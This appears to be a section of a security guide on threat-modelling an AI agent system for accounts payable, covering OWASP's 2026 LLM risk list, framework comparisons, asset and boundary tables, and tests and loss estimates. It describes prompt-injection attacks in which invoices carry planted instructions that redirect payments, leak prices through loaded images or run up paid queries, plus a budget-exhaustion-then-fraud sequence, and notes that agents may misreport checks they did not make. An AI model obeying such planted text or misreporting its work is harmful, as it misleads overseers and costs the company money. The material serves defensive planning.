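*The closest categories for two attacks on the accounts-payable system.*

A team can start with one framework and look up the corresponding risks in others, because OWASP has mapped its 2026 LLM risks to nine frameworks, including ATLAS, according to SC Media. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) merges ATLAS, the OWASP LLM list and a US government risk framework into one six-phase procedure. In a case study, the procedure identified indirect prompt injection as a critical risk, and the mitigation phase cut attack success from 80% to 15%. Identifying that risk is weak evidence for the method, because the OWASP list it uses already ranks prompt injection first.

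*ASTRIDE* (2025) automates threat modelling with AI models that read architecture diagrams and propose threats. A team still has to add facts that the diagrams don't show, such as how carefully the clerk reads the summary.

### OWASP's 2026 ranking

OWASP (2026) published the new LLM list in August.

| Risk | 2026 | 2025 | Example in accounts payable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | An invoice contains instructions |
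| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Order prices reach an outsider |
| Excessive agency | 3 | 6 | The payment agent can draft a transfer to any account |
| Supply chain | 4 | 3 | The company installs a tool that someone has altered |
| Data and model poisoning | 5 | 4 | Someone corrupts the data used to train the invoice reader |
| Unbounded consumption | 6 | 10 | One invoice leads to a hundred paid queries |
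| Misinformation | 7 | 9 | The summary wrongly reports that the accounts match |
| Hidden context exposure | 8 | 7 | An agent reveals its approval limits |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 9 | 8 | Planted text comes up first when an agent searches its memory |
| Improper output handling | 10 | 5 | The clerk's page loads an image whose address carries data |

Earlier editions of the OWASP ranking relied on practitioners' judgement alone. For 2026, OWASP also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI, and its classifiers could sort 6,639 of them, according to the security company ReversingLabs. The practitioners' vote counts for three quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one quarter. The project's leaders said that one noisy year of data should not override hundreds of practitioners, but should be able to move an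 entry when the data and the vote differ widely.

Prompt injection would have dropped out of OWASP's top ten if the ranking had relied on incident records alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that "fewer clean exploits reach a public database" because companies' teams work hard to defend against injection.

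This is plausible, but the data cannot confirm it. The count would also be low if attackers rarely used the method, and the same argument could be used to explain away a low count for any risk that companies spend money on. Two other explanations are likely. A record may describe the harm, such as a data leak, without the injection that caused it, and victims may never notice an injection.

The weighting does not fully explain the result either. If OWASP had simply averaged positions, prompt injection, at number 1 in the vote and number 11 or lower in the incident data, would score at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure would score 2, since Invicti describes it as the one entry on which vote and data fully agree, and would have taken first place. OWASP probably combined scores with uneven gaps between them, or kept prompt injection first partly by judgement.

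The case for that judgement rests more on how models work than on the count. Models still cannot reliably separate instructions from data, and every new tool that returns text written by outsiders gives attackers another place to plant instructions. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. But injection's high rank across all applications does not make it the most likely loss at a particular company.

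Misinformation shows the opposite pattern. Practitioners voted it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident record. Invicti attributes the gap to teams that still think of misinformation as a wrong answer in a chat window, although a wrong answer can now trigger a tool call. In accounts payable, the false bank account on a fraudster's invoice is as much a case of misinformation as of prompt injection, because the invoice can work without giving the agents any command.

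OWASP moved unbounded consumption up four places in its ranking after shifting the entry's focus from loss of service to the imbalance in cost between attacker and victim. The entry now recommends spending caps, cost controls that count tokens, and circuit breakers. It covers stolen credentials and manipulated workflows as well as crafted prompts, and most known cases are thefts of keys, so its higher rank does not show that planted documents have become a common cause of large bills.

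### Coverage of multi-agent threats and spending

Nguyen and colleagues' *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* offers a rare numerical comparison of 16 frameworks, each scored on a three-point scale against 193 threats specific to multi-agent systems. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, the group behind the agentic list, scored highest, at 65.3%.

The percentages probably make coverage look better than it is. The worst-covered category, non-determinism (the same input leading to different behaviour), averaged 1.231, which suggests that the scale runs from 1 to 3. If each percentage is an average divided by 3, a framework that covered none of the threats would still score 33.3%. OWASP's average would be 1.96, just under the researchers' expected minimum of 2. If a score of 1 counted as 0%, OWASP's coverage would be about 48%. This reading also fits the researchers' statement that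 no framework reached majority coverage of any category.

None of their nine categories is about spending. The AI that generated their list had to explain how each threat differed in kind from the risks of a single model, which may have excluded costs that one agent can run up alone. The scores are therefore a reasonable guide to gaps in coverage of shared memory, delegation and messages between agents, but they don't measure coverage of economic attacks.

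FINOS, a nonprofit that develops open-source software for the financial industry, includes denial of wallet in its catalogue of 32 threats. The entry covers expensive prompts, long documents split into many pieces, and agent loops without proper limits, and it links to five controls. FINOS's *Availability of Foundational Model* gives a fuller account, but groups the threat under availability with provider outages and servers that run out of memory. It mostly describes usage that becomes expensive by accident, and its one clear example of an attack is a query designed to extract training data.

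A team that starts from this entry will plan its capacity but may never ask which outsiders could drive up usage. FINOS's entry on indirect prompt injection lists hijacked decisions, wider privileges, unauthorised actions and stolen data, but not cost. Neither entry covers an invoice that steers an agent into making a hundred paid queries. The manufacturer's threat model therefore needs to list spending as an asset and trace how planted text could increase the bill.

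### Assets and outsiders

The manufacturer's team begins with what it has to protect, and asks who would notice a loss.

| Asset | Possible loss from one incident | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Money in the bank account | $40,000, a large transfer | The real supplier, when its payment fails to arrive |
| Supplier register | Every later payment to one supplier | The same supplier, perhaps a month later |
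| Order prices and mail | Hard to price; assume $20,000 | Possibly nobody |
| Model provider's key | $4,000 with a hard monthly cap; as much as $1 million without one | The finance department, from the bill |
| Budget for tokens and queries | The month's $4,000 | The finance department, or staff when the agents stop |
| Ability to pay on time | Late fees and delayed deliveries | Suppliers |

The outsiders who could cause these losses are strangers who know the mailbox address, someone who has taken over a registered supplier's mailbox, firms that edit their own profiles in the company-information service, the service's operator, and someone who has stolen the model key.

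The team leaves dishonest employees and attacks on the bank itself out of the threat model and records both exclusions, because a later reader may otherwise assume that the controls cover them.

### Boundaries where format checks are not enough

At each trust boundary, the team writes down what ordinary code can check from the data's form, what it needs to know about the data's meaning, and where a reliable answer could come from.

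| Boundary | Format check | Question about meaning | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox to mail reader | File type and length | Did this supplier send this invoice? | A call to the number in the register |
| Mail reader to shared memory | The amount is a number and the account number has the right length | Does the amount match the order, and does the account belong to the supplier? | Purchase order and supplier register |
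| Company-information service to research agent | The result has the expected fields | Does it justify another paid query? | A fixed limit, with exceptions decided by the clerk |
| Checking agent to orchestrator | The verdict is one of the permitted words | Did the agent actually make the comparison? | The log of its tool calls |
| Orchestrator to clerk | Every field contains a value | Do the facts support "all checks passed"? | Values that ordinary code copies from the register and the order |

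The team can answer three of these questions from the company's own records. The other two need a person's judgement or a set limit, because no company record shows whether a particular email is genuine or how many related firms are worth looking up. If the team uses another language model to answer those two, it should list that model as another component that reads text written by outsiders.

### Eight threats to accounts payable

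The team then traces text written by outsiders from each entry point to an asset. For each path, it chooses a control that would hold even if a model acted on the text, and a test of that control.

| Threat | Type | Path | Main controls | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to a fraudster | Planted text | Invoice with a new account → shared memory → payment agent → clerk | Drafting tool takes accounts only from the register | Send an invoice with a changed account; no draft to that account should appear |
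| False entry in the register | Planted text | Letter about new bank details → clerk's summary → employee edits the register | A second employee calls the number already on file | Send such a letter; the register should not change before someone records a call |
| Leak of order prices | Planted text | Instruction in an attachment → shared memory → checking agent → clerk's page | No outside links or images on the page; no outside addresses for agents that read orders | Put a made-up price in a test order and search outgoing traffic for it |
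| Very long attachment | Spending | Attachment → mail reader → shared memory → other agents | Length limit; only fixed fields in shared memory | Send a 125,000-token file and compare its cost with an ordinary invoice's |
| Runaway company queries | Spending | Profile listing hundreds of firms → research agent → paid queries | Five queries per invoice; $3 for the research agent | Return 300 firms from a test server and count the queries on the bill |
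| Tool that never finishes | Spending | Tool result → research agent → more calls | Limits on rounds and time; $5 per run | Use a test server that always asks the agent to try again |
| Stolen model key | Spending | Outsider → agent that can read the key → thief's own requests | Key kept outside the agents; hard monthly cap | Search everything the agents can read for the key; confirm that the cap stops requests |
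| Spent budget as cover for fraud | Both | Costly invoices → empty budget → manual handling → clerk pays a false account | The same drafting tool and register for manual payments | Use up a test budget, then submit a false invoice for manual handling |

The last threat arises from one of the manufacturer's own controls, the daily budget for unknown senders. These senders share $20 a day, and each run can cost up to $5, so four invoices that reach that limit use up the budget. After that, invoices from unknown senders go to a clerk. A fraudster who copies a real supplier's invoice but sends it from a new address counts as an unknown sender. The fraudster can therefore use up the budget with four emails, then send a fifth that asks for the money. The fifth skips the agents' checks and goes to a clerk who may have a backlog.

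Neither half of the attack looks serious alone. The finance department would record a $20 loss, contained by the limit, and the security team would find no hijacked agent. The clerk should have to use the drafting tool that accepts accounts only from the register. Before the clerk pays any later invoices, someone should also read the ones that used up the budget.

### Running the tests

The team runs these tests on a copy of the system whose drafting tool cannot send money. It judges the result by what happened, such as a draft in the bank's tool or a charge on the bill, and ignores the agent's description of what it did. The tests also need their own budget, or a successful economic attack in a test could stop the real department from paying its suppliers.

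One failed attack is weak evidence that a model will resist the next one. If 300 varied invoices all fail to produce a fraudulent draft, the attack's true success rate for invoices of that kind is probably below 1%, since a rate of 1% would give 300 failures only about one time in twenty. At $1.42 each, the 300 runs would cost $426. The result applies only to the kinds of text the testers tried, and an attacker may write a better invoice. A test of a fixed rule, such as the register check, needs far fewer repetitions.

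Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, doubts that companies can secure agents through approvals and gates. He told ReversingLabs that an agent generates its behaviour anew in every run, so nobody can approve it beforehand, and he recommends detecting failures quickly and letting the system adapt. His objection is weak for ordinary invoices, because the drafting tool can refuse an unregistered account whatever the agent does. It is stronger for disputed invoices, where the team cannot list all the reasonable actions in advance, so the manufacturer should rely more on monitoring and on the clerk for those.

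### Estimating the risk

A team can estimate the expected monthly loss from a threat by multiplying the number of attempts, the share that succeed and the loss from each success. Suppose fraudsters send the manufacturer 20 planted invoices a month, 1% of them succeed, and each success costs $40,000:

20 × 0.01 × $40,000 = $8,000 a month

The $8,000 monthly loss is an average. The manufacturer would lose $40,000 about once every five months and nothing in between. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a month is about 18%, and the chance of a year without one is about 9%. A year without a success would suggest, but not prove, that the estimate is too high.

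The average also doesn't show how bad one month could be. If all 20 invoices contain the same text, they may all succeed or all fail. The expected loss would still be $8,000, but it would come from a 1% chance of losing $800,000 in a single month, which a small manufacturer might not survive.

Now suppose the company adopts an approval rule under which a second employee must call the supplier before any account receives more than $5,000 in a month. If the rule always works, no fraud can take more than $5,000:

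20 × 0.01 × $5,000 = $1,000 a month

The limit has to apply to the month's total for each account, or a fraudster could send eight invoices for $5,000 each. If the rule requires 300 five-minute calls a month, the calls take 25 hours, which costs $1,000 at $40 an hour. The manufacturer would spend that $1,000 to save $7,000. On average, the rule saves more than it costs as long as more than about 0.14% of planted invoices succeed.

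### Uncertain inputs

The 1% is a guess. Rates in published injection tests range from zero to more than half, and none of the tests used this company's agents. The number of planted invoices is also uncertain, because the company can count only those it detects. The team can try low, middle and high values for the least certain inputs and see whether the order of the threats changes.

| Threat | Assumptions | Low | Middle | High |
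|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payment, no approval rule | 20 invoices; 0.1%, 1% or 3% succeed; $40,000 each | $800 | $8,000 | $24,000 |
| Fraudulent payment, with approval rule | The same, but $5,000 each | $100 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Leak of order prices | 20 documents; 0.1%, 0.5% or 2% succeed; $20,000 each | $400 | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| Stolen model key, no spending cap | 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% chance a month; loss of $14,000, $100,000 or $1 million | $14 | $500 | $10,000 |
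| Runaway queries, no limit per run | 20 invoices; 1%, 20% or 50% succeed; $130 each | $26 | $520 | $1,300 |

*Expected loss per month. All inputs are illustrative assumptions.*

Fraudulent payments rank first in every column without the approval rule. Once the rule is in place, the leak of order prices ranks first in the low and middle columns, so the manufacturer should turn next to the clerk's page and the agents' outside addresses. Even with the rule, fraud would exceed the middle estimate for leaks if more than 2% of planted invoices succeeded. The team's 300 test invoices could help show whether the success rate is that high.

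The stolen key's rank changes most across the columns. It is last in the low and middle columns, but first in the high column once the approval rule is in place. Its average loss is hard to estimate reliably because the theft is rare and the possible loss ranges from $14,000 to $1 million. A hard monthly cap of $4,000 would cut the high estimate from $10,000 to $40. The manufacturer should set that cap early despite the low middle estimate, because it costs little and makes the uncertainty about the thief's spending unimportant.

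Runaway queries never rank above third. This ranking is consistent with the lack of confirmed cases, but the estimate assumes that the attacker sends only 20 invoices. Without spending limits, an attacker who sent 2,000 in a month at the middle success rate would cost the manufacturer $52,000. The $5 limit per run and the shared budget for unknown senders prevent this.

Expected loss is a poor guide for a few decisions. The team cannot estimate the loss from a false entry in the supplier register until it knows how many payments would follow before someone noticed. Multiplying separate estimates for the two halves of the combined attack would understate the risk, because the order of events matters and a fraudster would send the costly invoices to make the false one more likely to succeed. It is better to require controls for these threats outright than to rank them by an invented number.

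### When to redo the model

The manufacturer should finish its first threat model before it deploys the agents, and revisit the model when one of its assumptions changes. In related comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, FINOS asked the Board to emphasise risks from the architecture of agent systems and from gradual changes to that architecture, as well as risks from the underlying AI model.

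Several changes call for a review:

- **A new tool, permission or source of text.** Giving the checking agent a web search would connect order prices to the outside world and add a path to the price-leak threat.
- **A new use.** FINOS warns that people start to use agents beyond the purpose that a company has validated. If clerks begin forwarding expense claims to the mailbox, employees become a new group of writers.
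- **A new model or new settings.** Providers can change a model without notice, and FINOS recommends recording the exact version. After any change, the team should repeat the injection tests and compare the cost of an ordinary invoice.
- **A change to an outside tool.** The host can save each tool's description and alert the team when the text differs.
- **A changed limit.** An employee who raises the $5 limit to finish one difficult invoice may leave it raised for all later ones.
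- **An incident or a near miss.** The team should check whether its diagram contains the path that the attacker used, even if a control stopped the attack.

Most of these reviews can be short. When an agent gets a new tool, the team has to redraw the arrows into and out of that agent. A new model doesn't change the diagram, but it makes the measured success rates out of date. If only the number of attacks changes, the team just recalculates the estimates. For example, if the mail filter finds 60 planted invoices in a month instead of 20, the estimate for fraudulent payments under the approval rule rises from $1,000 to $3,000, above the middle estimate for leaked prices.
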